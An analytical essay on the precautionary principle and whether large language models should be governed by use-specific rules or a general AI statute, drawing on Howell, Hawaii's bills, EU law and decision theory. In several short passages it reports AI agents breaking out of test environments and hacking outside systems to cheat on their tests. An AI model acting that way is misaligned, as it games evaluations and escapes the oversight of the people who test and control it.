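# The Precautionary Principle and the Choice Between Case-by-Case Rules and a General AI Statute for Large Language Models

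## What do precaution, case-by-case rules and an over-arching statute mean?

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. The principle developed in environmental policy, where governments had to decide about pollutants before scientists agreed on their effects. Lawmakers have since applied it to food safety, chemicals, health and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the current argument concerns large language models, which are programs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from vast amounts of text and can then converse, write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. Governments must decide whether to restrict these models before anyone has proved that they do harm, and whether to write separate rules for each use of a model or a single statute for AI as a whole.

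People often answer the question of how much precaution to take together with the question of whether to regulate case by case or through a general statute. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the policy researcher Bronwyn Howell traces the European Union's general AI law to the precautionary principle, argues that this kind of law suits language models badly, and prefers "case-based regulation for specific applications". A reader could agree with Howell about precaution but still prefer a general statute, or the reverse.

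### Where the principle came from

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, care taken in advance. Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, finds the idea in the West German government's first environmental programme, of 1971, as a vague political maxim that meant little more than prevention. In the government's 1976 environmental report, environmental policy had to go beyond "warding off imminent hazards", in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's translation, and clearing up damage. It also had to protect natural resources and use them with care.

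German lawyers then distinguished between danger and precaution, a distinction that is still central. If damage is probable, there is a danger, and the state has an ordinary duty to avert it. Precaution covers the earlier stage, where there is only a suspicion. According to *Precautionary principle*, by Germany's federal environment agency (the Umweltbundesamt), the state may then act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the suspected risk has to refute them. The response can be as mild as a measure to obtain more information and need not be a ban.

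The precautionary principle became international when ministers from the states around the North Sea met in London on 24 and 25 November 1987. OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987) records that they accepted that "a precautionary approach is necessary" against the most dangerous substances. The commitment covered only that sea and that class of pollutants. The approach might require controls on what entered the sea before anyone had clear proof of a causal link; Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999) reprints the wording.

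Five years later, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) extended precaution to the whole environment, with qualifications: states apply it "according to their capabilities", against threats of "serious or irreversible damage", by "cost-effective measures". In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty put the principle into European law as Article 130r, now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes the treaty's requirement that European environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle". The treaty does not define the principle. The European Commission added some detail in February 2000, with guidance that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both acting and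 not acting, and revised when the science changes.

The most quoted strong wording came from a private meeting in January 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their statement put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The United Nations' World Charter for Nature had held in 1982 that activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. That is much stricter than the 1992 Rio Declaration, so the wording did not become steadily stricter over time.

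### Three wordings side by side

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. Three show the range: the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement, and a 2002 formulation by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder, which some scholars call "super-strong".

| | Weak (Rio, 1992) | Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | "Super-strong" (Blackwelder, 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Threat of harm to health or the environment, with no threshold of seriousness | Risk of significant damage, with scientific uncertainty about its nature or likelihood |
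| Role of cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity | On the proponent of the activity |
| Standard of proof | No mention | No mention | Evidence that the damage will not occur |

Under the weak form, set out in Rio, a government may decline to act because a measure costs too much, but not merely because the science is unsettled. Under Rio alone, a regulator who wants a restriction would normally still have to make the case for it. The strong form, set out in Wingspread, differs in kind because it decides who loses when the evidence is thin on both sides. It requires the activity to wait until its proponent has made the case for safety.

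But a rule that assigns the burden of proof must also say how much proof is enough. Drug approval in the United States sets a moderate standard. As AEI describes the system, a company must test a new drug extensively before the Food and Drug Administration lets it on the market, and the company must show that the drug meets acceptable safety standards. It does not have to show that the drug will never hurt a patient. Read literally, Blackwelder's formula does require that kind of proof, which is more than a criminal court demands. It would stop an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

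Much of the hostility to the principle is directed at this last, super-strong version. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reduces precaution to the demand "Never do anything for the first time." That is a fair complaint about the super-strong form but a poor description of the Rio Declaration. Whether it applies to the strong form, which falls in between, depends on a standard of proof that the Wingspread participants did not set.

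### Kinds of not knowing, and two ways to be wrong

"Scientific uncertainty" covers several situations that decision theorists keep apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines them in the usual way:

- **Risk:** we know the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities.
- **Uncertainty:** we know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities.
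- **Ignorance:** we do not know all the possible outcomes.

For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the rate of wrong answers to typical questions is a risk, because testers can estimate it by putting ten thousand such questions to the chatbot and having doctors mark the answers. The number of people who will skip a visit to the doctor because the chatbot reassured them is an uncertainty, because anyone can foresee the outcome but nobody has a dependable figure before release. There may also be effects on patients or on medicine that no one has thought of.

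Cousy, following the economist Frank Knight, notes that insurers can price a risk but not an uncertainty, and quotes the economist Christian Gollier's formula that precaution is to uncertainty what prevention is to risk. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that generative AI mostly involves uncertainty, and that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. If so, some requirements to prove safety will fail too, because a developer cannot test for an effect that no one has imagined.

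A regulator who must decide without knowing whether something is safe may restrict it when it is safe (a false alarm, or type I error) or allow it when it is harmful (a missed harm, or type II error). Asbestos is the standard example of a missed harm, because by the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. False alarms are harder to see because the people who would have gained from a blocked product seldom know it, and their loss is sometimes more than money. Reason quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 that making new things harder to try leaves existing hazards in place.

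Without better evidence, a regulator can usually reduce missed harms only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Precaution leans towards false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is why the economists the OECD cites describe precaution as a way to manage the wait for better science. Formal decision rules can set how far a regulator should lean. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

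### Who makes a language model, and who puts it to use

The developer, the company that trains the model, first runs a very large body of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on example conversations and graded answers until it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

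In the last stage, deployment, the developer may offer the model to the public as its own chatbot. Often another company, the deployer, rents access over the internet, adds standing instructions and its own documents, and sells the result as a tutor, a legal assistant or a symptom checker. The developer then controls the training and most of the adaptation, the deployer controls the purpose, the audience and the checks around the product, and the user decides what to ask. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall the model or stop others from retraining it.

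Most earlier AI systems had one job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how the builder of a predictive model starts from a particular task, expresses it in training data and aims for a model that performs it. A language model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many tasks and go into many products. The people who know most about how it works may know nothing about the clinic or classroom that uses it, where staff may know very little about the model.

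### One chatbot under different kinds of law

Suppose a company rents a language model and sells it as an app that tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor.

Under case-by-case rules, the law that applies to a language model depends on how the model is used. A medical-device regulator might treat a health app built on the model as a device and ask for clinical evidence. A consumer-protection rule might forbid the app from posing as a licensed physician. A company that built a hiring tool on the same model would face different rules and probably a different agency. This approach is also called sectoral or vertical regulation.

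An over-arching statute (also called comprehensive or horizontal) is one law that covers the symptom checker, the hiring tool and everything else that counts as AI. It can sort uses by risk and put medical advice in a strict class. The EU's AI Act, the best-known example, does this with some uses. There are also developer-level rules, which place duties on the company that trained the model even if no patient ever uses it.

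Pre-market approval and liability differ in when the law acts, and either can be used with case-by-case rules or a general statute. With pre-market approval, the company may not sell the app until a regulator has accepted its evidence of safety. With liability, the company may sell at once, and a patient who delayed treatment on the app's advice can sue afterwards. The patient usually has to prove fault or a defect, and that it caused the injury. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. But under the European product-liability directive of 1985, Cousy explains, a producer could escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. Unless a member state had removed that defence, the victim of an unforeseeable defect could end up bearing the loss.

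Here, "case-by-case" rules are rules written for each use of a language model. Howell's phrase, "use-case specific rather than generic", is clearer, because to a lawyer "case-by-case" suggests judges deciding disputes one at a time. Legislatures, agencies and professional boards write most of these rules, and some come from court rulings.

A person with chest pain may skip the symptom checker and ask a general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical product. A rule that applies only to medical products might not cover that conversation. A general statute that sorts systems by intended use might not cover it either if the chatbot wasn't intended for medical use.

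### How broad a law is and how strict it is

These definitions do not tie the over-arching form to precaution. German nuclear licensing, which Cousy discusses, covers a single industry but is strict. The authorities may license a plant only if the operator has taken every precaution against damage that the state of science and technology requires. American drug approval is also sectoral. A legislature could, by contrast, pass a statute for all of AI that required little more than a label.

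Hawaii has tried several of these combinations. Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or Senate Bill 2572, is an unusually explicit attempt to write the strong form of the precautionary principle into AI law. The bill defined the principle in three parts: government must take preventive action under uncertainty; the innovator must show that the innovation does not cause harm; and the state must regulate anything that poses a "substantial possible risk" to the environment or to people's health and safety, even if the evidence for that risk is speculative. A new state office would have applied the principle, and nobody could have deployed an AI product in Hawaii without first submitting "affirmative proof" of its safety.

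The bill was strikingly broad, with no exemption for trivial products. It was also unfinished. The fines were left blank, and one heading referred to "prior written approval" although the clause beneath it required only that the company submit its proof. The bill set no standard of proof, but products that the office judged riskier would have faced a heavier burden, which suggests a standard short of Blackwelder's certainty.

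Both Senate committees that heard the bill deferred it on 15 February 2024, as LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) shows. The House version lasted slightly longer. According to Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 29-24* (2024), three individuals testified in favour, and the opponents included an insurer, a technology-industry group and the department that would have housed the new office. The committee found that such an office "may be premature" and replaced it with a working group. The amended bill stalled before the House Finance Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) lists it as dead.

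Senator Mike Gabbard reintroduced the precautionary text almost word for word in January 2026 as Senate Bill 2923 (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bill's last recorded action is a referral to committees on 30 January (LegiList, *SB 2923*, 2026). The legislature adjourned on 8 May (Legislative Reference Bureau, 2026) without enacting it.

The evidence that Hawaii's lawmakers rejected strong precaution is weak, because a milder general bill also failed. It would have required incident reports and impact assessments for high-risk systems, and a committee deferred it in February 2026 (LegiList, *SB 2967*, 2026). *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI* (Fukumoto, 2026) reports that the session produced no general framework. Lawmakers may instead have objected to breadth, cost, or acting so early.

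The Hawaii State Legislature did pass a case-by-case rule. Act 248, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 July, covers AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting human relationship. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial where a reasonable person would take it for a human, must have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and may not have the companion claim that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. They also may not give users they know to be minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. The legislators cited "significant concerns" from reporting, research and investigations and did not wait for settled proof of harm, so the Act is weak-form precaution in practice, though the phrase does not appear in it. The Act gives users no right to sue, and a developer is not liable for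 violations by another company that turns the developer's model into a companion.

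## Are language models different from what earlier safety law dealt with?

Hawaii's companion law addresses one use of a language model and the harms legislators expected from it. Bronwyn Howell thinks lawmakers should generally work this way, because language models are so unlike earlier products, and earlier AI, that broad safety rules will not fit them. The European Commission's science and ethics advisers also hold that AI is exceptional, so they want more testing before release. That premise alone cannot support both conclusions, so each side must also be relying on other assumptions.

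### Howell's argument

The September 2024 paper for AEI gives the outline, and Howell's October report on uncertainty fills it in. Pieced together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Precautionary law works through risk management. Before a product goes on sale, somebody lists the harms it might do, estimates how likely and how bad they are, and tests the product against the list.
2. This suits "big data" AI, the older kind of system that scores loan applications or flags suspicious payments, because its builders work towards ever greater precision.
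3. Generative pretrained transformers (the "GPT" in ChatGPT) are open-ended. People put them to purposes the developer never had in mind, in workplaces and households that are unpredictable themselves.
4. Nobody can therefore complete the list in step 1. Rules that depend on it will cover the harms of the last generation of technology and miss the new ones.
5. Lawmakers should write rules for specific uses, accept that some harm will happen while society learns, and arrange redress for it, perhaps through insurance.

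AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind step 4. In it, Howell writes that to manage a harm, a regulator must be able to define it, detect it and design an instrument against it, and that the instrument should cost less than the harm it averts. Harms from language models are hard to define because even the developers do not know why a model produces a particular output. The risks they document will therefore mostly be ones they have already met, such as bias or wrong answers on a set task.

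Step 1 treats precaution as a kind of risk management, but according to *Synthetic futures and competition law*, precaution complements ordinary risk management under uncertainty and ignorance, and sometimes replaces it. If Howell is right that nobody can list the harms of a language model, that is an argument against statutes that rely on such lists, not against the precautionary principle. A cautious regulator who accepted step 4 might have models released in stages, or to fewer people at first.

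Step 2 overstates how predictable the older systems were. Howell sometimes calls them "good old-fashioned" AI, which normally means programs that follow hand-written logical rules, and sometimes "big data" AI, which learns statistical patterns from records. Big data systems also surprised their builders. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that some predictive systems failed because the task in their training data differed slightly from the job they had to do.

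The biggest gap comes before step 5. If nobody can list the uses of a language model, no legislature can write a rule for each of them, and the person with chest pain who asks a general chatbot will still not be covered. There is also a tension in Howell's treatment of the EU. In the *Regulating AI* interview (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell complains that the EU's high-risk list picks out sensitive situations and sectors and ignores the risk of the software itself. But rules for specific uses more or less amount to a list of sensitive situations.

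*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion by a better argument. Predictive systems mostly help somebody make a decision about a person. Hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening therefore raise the same worries about fairness and explanation, and one general law can address them together. A language model may also screen tenants, but it may write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code too, and these uses raise quite different worries. The features common to all its uses are technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules based on those features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". On this view, use-specific rules are better because regulators can know what to look for within a single use without having to foresee every use.

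### Six claimed differences

Most of the features that Howell and others point to have some precedent, though some precedents are closer than others.

Language models have no fixed purpose, but this is also true of ordinary computers. *The 'AI problem'* notes that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described software in 2005 as a "generative technology" because it gives unmodified hardware new functions. Medicines can also be put to new uses, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a condition that the Food and Drug Administration never assessed it for. In both cases, an identifiable person, the programmer or the prescribing doctor, chooses the new purpose and can answer for it, whereas a chatbot user can choose a new purpose by typing a sentence.

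This also makes testing harder. To check a loan-scoring model, evaluators hold back some past cases and compare the model's answers with the known outcomes. They know what they are measuring and which inputs to expect, and another team can repeat the test. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* explains that when a model will answer anything, evaluators fall back on testing general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that can have little connection to real work.

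Howell puts more weight on abilities that are discovered only after training. With a new medicine, Howell tells Pethokoukis, it is fairly obvious who might suffer, "because it's the people who take it". This is too simple, because overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug. Howell also writes in a paper for AEI that drugs must be monitored after approval because nobody can anticipate all their effects. Drug law has dealt with hidden effects for decades by requiring trials before approval and surveillance afterwards.

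The molecule in an approved pill stays the same, whatever doctors later learn about it, but other people can add abilities to a language model after its developer has finished testing, by training it further or finding better ways to instruct it. Simple changes of this kind have produced dramatic gains in performance, so test results for a language model go out of date faster than those from a drug trial.

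Howell says a medicine company has contracts with the firms that handle its product and can control how it reaches the market. An AI product, by contrast, may contain open-source software from upstream and pass through several developers downstream. American product liability law already deals with products that involve several companies. An injured person can sue any company in the chain of sale, and the court lets the companies settle who finally pays. The maker of a component usually pays only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it. But that rule works only if a court can still tell the component from the product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* observes that once a deployer has retrained a model, there is no way to separate the component from the product and see whose work caused the harm.

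Chemical regulation offers another precedent. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and also an ingredient of mustard gas, and its manufacturers cannot control what the last buyer does with it. Governments restrict its export and require producers to declare it, whatever use the producers intended. So a long supply chain is not in itself a reason to exempt the first company from regulation. The argument for exemption is even weaker for the largest language models, because only a few companies train them and many of those companies rent out access, which they can cut off.

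A model with downloadable weights cannot be recalled once people have copied it. Howell thinks unexpected harm is most likely to come from open models and notes that they are exempt from most risk-management duties, according to HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*. The closest precedent is probably a living organism. When biologists learned in the 1970s to splice genes from one species into another (recombinant DNA), some worried that an altered microbe might escape and multiply, and they paused certain experiments until they had agreed on containment.

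European law later singled out crops made with recombinant DNA. In response, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield the same commercial traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law targeted. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* uses the case as a warning against rules that single out a technique. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of training computation could similarly push developers towards models that stay below the threshold but have the same capabilities.

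Speed of change is harder to compare. Software companies have long sent out updates overnight, but an update to a word processor seldom lets it do a different kind of work. In the May 2024 interview, the examples of known harms were bias, political content and deepfakes. By September 2026, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, was describing autonomous agents that had broken out of their test environments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. Howell infers from the speed that rules will always lag. That's plausible, but Howell's advice to wait for more information has the same weakness, because companies may replace a model before researchers understand it.

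Agents are the newest item on the list and the one with the least precedent in product-safety law. An agent is a model that is given a goal and chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach it, such as running programs or sending messages. Nguyen mentions cases, including OpenAI's of July 2026, in which agents hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. Computer worms and autopilots also operate without anyone steering them, but they follow routines that a programmer wrote beforehand, while an agent can come up with steps that nobody wrote or expected.

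Some people deny that language models pose new kinds of harm. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) examined the severe harms that a state advisory group had listed and found them "not qualitatively different" from those of the internet and social media. This seems right for fraud, impersonation and false information, where existing law can help a good deal. The agent incidents of 2026 have made the position harder to defend than it was in March 2025.

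### What can 123 incidents show?

Howell has some evidence that waiting has been safe so far. A Stanford University report counted 123 AI incidents in 2023, and Howell tells Pethokoukis that this is an "infinitesimally small proportion" compared with the number of people using these tools every day.

Nobody can calculate that proportion from the figure. It covers AI of every kind but includes only incidents that someone noticed, linked to AI and reported to a database, and the number of uses is missing. The incidents can also range in scale from a single insulting reply to a faulty system that affected thousands of people.

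A database could miss most serious harms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people ask chatbots 100 million questions a day and one answer in a million does serious harm. That makes 100 serious harms a day, or 36,500 a year, and a database with 123 entries would have caught about one in three hundred of them. Under-reporting might be much milder than this, but no one could tell from the count alone.

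Stanford's next report gave 233 incidents for 2024, up 56 per cent, which means that the figure for 2023 had risen to about 149 as late reports came in. The increase could come from more use, more harm or more attention from journalists.

Two months after the interview, Howell wrote for AEI that nobody can identify unknown risks in advance or even detect them afterwards. If so, a low number of detected harms is poor evidence that few harms occur. It is also poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters, which would be absent from most years' figures.

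### The man with the red flag

Howell's most frequent historical example is the law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of motor cars. According to AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), regulators in the late nineteenth century knew the danger of runaway horses and applied that fear to a machine that was easier to control. The public lost the benefit of faster travel, and pedestrians came to rely on the flag instead of learning to watch out for cars.

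But Parliament wrote the British law for steam-driven traction engines, not motor cars. As Public Record Office Victoria explains, the clause dates from 1865 and amended an 1861 Act on these farm and industrial machines, which hauled loads along public roads. The 1861 Act had allowed engines of up to 12 tons and speeds of up to 10 miles an hour. The amendment cut the speed limit to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom carried the flag.

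The flag requirement also ended before cars arrived. Montgomery's *Past Imperfect* counts the belief that British and Irish motorists needed a flag until 1896 among the "most enduring myths of early motoring". Parliament rescinded the requirement in 1878, a date Motor Sport's *Red Flag* also gives, though someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle. Cars began to arrive from France and Germany only in the early 1890s, in small numbers.

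Howell's later version, in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), is more careful. It quotes the 1865 text and says that the law covered locomotives first and cars later, although it still dates the repeal to 1896. It also says, without giving figures, that many more people were harmed after the rules ended because they had never learned how fast the vehicles could go. The article's other case, a Vermont law of 1894 that lasted two years, does date from the age of the car.

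The corrected history still supports Howell's worry about old categories. The law put light cars in the same category as heavy steam engines, and the rules for those engines held back motoring in Britain for several years. But this history gives little support to rules by use. The 1865 Act was already a narrow rule about one kind of machine on public roads, and Parliament solved the problem in 1896 with a technical threshold, exempting vehicles that weighed less than three tons.

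Howell wrote in 2024 that the public had more to fear from "self-willed horses" than from an engine "with no will of its own". That comparison suits AI agents poorly, because an agent that picks its own route to a goal is more like the horse in this respect.

### Who pays under European law?

Howell's description of European liability law is also unreliable. According to the September 2024 paper for AEI, the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the AI Act, would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The paper also says the directive would presume other operators were at fault unless they could show that they had taken due care.

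The directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 kept the ordinary requirement of fault, with no strict liability, but made it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and under certain conditions it could presume that the company's fault had led to the harmful output. Howell's two-tier scheme looks much more like one that the European Parliament recommended in October 2020. Two months earlier, Howell had described a different version to AEI's readers, in which developers could be strictly liable if they had breached a regulatory duty.

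The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did revise its product-liability directive in October 2024. The new version treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defect, even without proof that they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

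This matters because step 5 of the argument depends on redress. Howell objects to laws that push all the risk onto developers, and asks what share society should bear. Now that the AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn, a European harmed by careless use of an AI system that has no defect generally has to prove fault under national law without the help the directive would have given. Society, or at least the victim, already bears more of the risk than Howell's account suggests.

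### The opposite conclusion

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It calls AI "an exceptional technology" because of the speed of its development and its reach into all parts of life, and says that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". Howell could agree with these claims, but the advisers also recommend that the EU enforce its AI Act fully. They think lower-risk applications may move faster, but that deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

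Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because their capabilities may be new and their risks poorly understood. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome. Howell warned in 2024 that heavy compliance costs would leave the field to the richest companies. Still, Microsoft draws the same inference as the advisers, that the less people know about a system, the more they should find out before releasing it.

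Howell and the advisers differ on whether society can repair its mistakes in time. Howell assumes that society can notice and repair the harm that happens while it learns, and so recommends in the interview that governments "wait to get a little bit more information" and keep their tools ready in case of disaster. The advisers assume that for some deployments the repair will come too late or not at all.

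Howell and the advisers disagree less than they appear to, because Howell accepts their principle in at least one case. Howell wrote for AEI in July 2024 that, where there is a real but unknown chance of catastrophe, the time to stop a release is when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems have reached that point.

Howell might answer that regulation is also hard to reverse. AEI's *AI Regulation Increases Certainty but for Whom* objects that regulating a diverse technology too soon "closes off options". The traction-engine laws support this, since Britain did not exempt light cars from them until 1896. But Parliament could repeal its law once it saw the harm, whereas no one can recall model weights from thousands of private computers. This seems a good reason to side with the advisers about published weights and highly autonomous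 agents, but it is a poor reason to delay a homework tutor that its owner can switch off in an afternoon.

The advisers' argument also depends on stronger testing finding something. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* doubts the value of testing a model apart from its use. It criticises SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, because it would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, when much depends on who later uses the model and how. The paper still accepts rules aimed at the technology itself on three conditions: regulating by use is impractical for the risk in question; the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

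Whether testing a model before release helps probably depends on the question. Testers can put an agent in a sealed environment and see whether it tries to get out, but they have no comparable way to learn how many patients will stop going to the doctor once the model is available.

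## When is it rational to restrict a technology before harm is shown?

Howell and the European Commission's advisers agree that governments should sometimes restrict a system before anyone has shown that it does harm, but they disagree about when. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well with incomplete information, offers several rules for deciding this. Two well-known objections, if they succeed, mean that no precautionary rule can tell governments when to restrict a system.

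### Is the principle incoherent?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein interprets the strong form of the principle as requiring regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however costly the rules. He objects that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some possible risk.

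One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have killed more than a hundred people a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Sunstein adds that large expenditures also tend to damage health, so the strong form forbids the stricter limit too, because it creates a possible health risk of its own. Similarly, blocking the symptom checker protects patients it would wrongly reassure but harms patients it would have sent to a doctor in time.

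Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. For instance, they feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations require a serious threat, and in cases such as asbestos the risks were very unequal. This reply works better for the Rio Declaration than for the Wingspread Statement, which sets no threshold of seriousness. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test. A regulator should choose the harm to be avoided, then set the standard of evidence just high enough that the same rule does not also forbid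 the precaution. A regulator who would ban the symptom checker on speculation alone would also have to reject the ban, because speculation about harm to patients who go without it would count equally. The regulator must therefore require better evidence.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form of the principle as a rule about who has to do the research. If only the firm bears the burden of proof, the rule does not forbid everything. But its defenders then have to explain why that burden should apply to new products but not to bans.

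Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. He suggests matching the response to the evidence of harm, with more research if the evidence is weak, public disclosure if it is somewhat stronger, and controls if it is stronger still.

The other objection is more formal. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves two theorems which are meant to show that no version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between acts that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the premises of the more powerful theorem:

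- **Precaution:** if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. (The chances must not be negligible.)
- **Archimedes:** if an act's ordinary results get worse, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome will exactly make up for this.
- **Dominance:** never prefer an act that does no better than its rival in any state of the world.
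- **Total order:** preferences cover every pair of acts and do not run in circles.

Roughly, the trouble comes from the first two conditions, Archimedes and Precaution. Suppose one plan for releasing a model, B, has worse ordinary results than another, A, but its chance of disaster is lower by just enough to make the plans equally good. Archimedes implies that such a plan B exists. Precaution implies that B is better than A because it is less likely to end in disaster, which contradicts their being equally good.

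Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises. The theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has one, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy ozone. The Archimedes premise, which Peterson introduced for this proof, assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of a fatal outcome, which many supporters of precaution deny. The first premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it would favour an act with five separate 2% chances of disaster over one with a single 3% chance. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson argues that each objection can be answered. Boyer-Kassem replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), and neither has conceded.

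The theorem does not seem to apply to the weak form of the principle. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures and does not say that the option with the lower chance of disaster is always preferable, so it does not imply Peterson's first premise. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants both to avoid fatal outcomes no matter what and to trade them off against benefits. Peterson still accepts that the principle can guide argument or give a reason to reverse the burden of proof.

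### Planning for the worst case

If some version of the principle is coherent, it still needs a way to choose. Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. Its weakness is easy to see in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

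Maximin ranks A above B because A's worst result is 6 and B's is 5. The ranking would be the same even if scenario 1 were 99% likely, when B's expected value would be 14.9 and A's only 6.99.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
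3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The risk that a model escapes human control and kills people on a vast scale seems to meet the first condition. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, says there are no reliable estimates of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, but this is a personal judgement.

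The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is the hardest to meet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development ends in extinction, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Someone who thinks this way cares a great deal about the gains, as might a patient with an untreatable disease. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, but Aaronson would presumably reject that too. The condition is easier to meet if the choice is between releasing now and releasing in a year, because waiting would give up only a year of benefits.

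Extinction is unacceptable, as the third condition requires, but the minimum outcome that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. A ban in one country guarantees very little if a company elsewhere releases a similar model. The threat must also be realistic. Häggström cites laboratory studies in which AI systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 make some loss of control credible. But extinction would require many further steps, and evidence for the first steps is only weak evidence for the last. On balance, Gardiner's conditions support a delay agreed by several countries more than a permanent ban by one of them.

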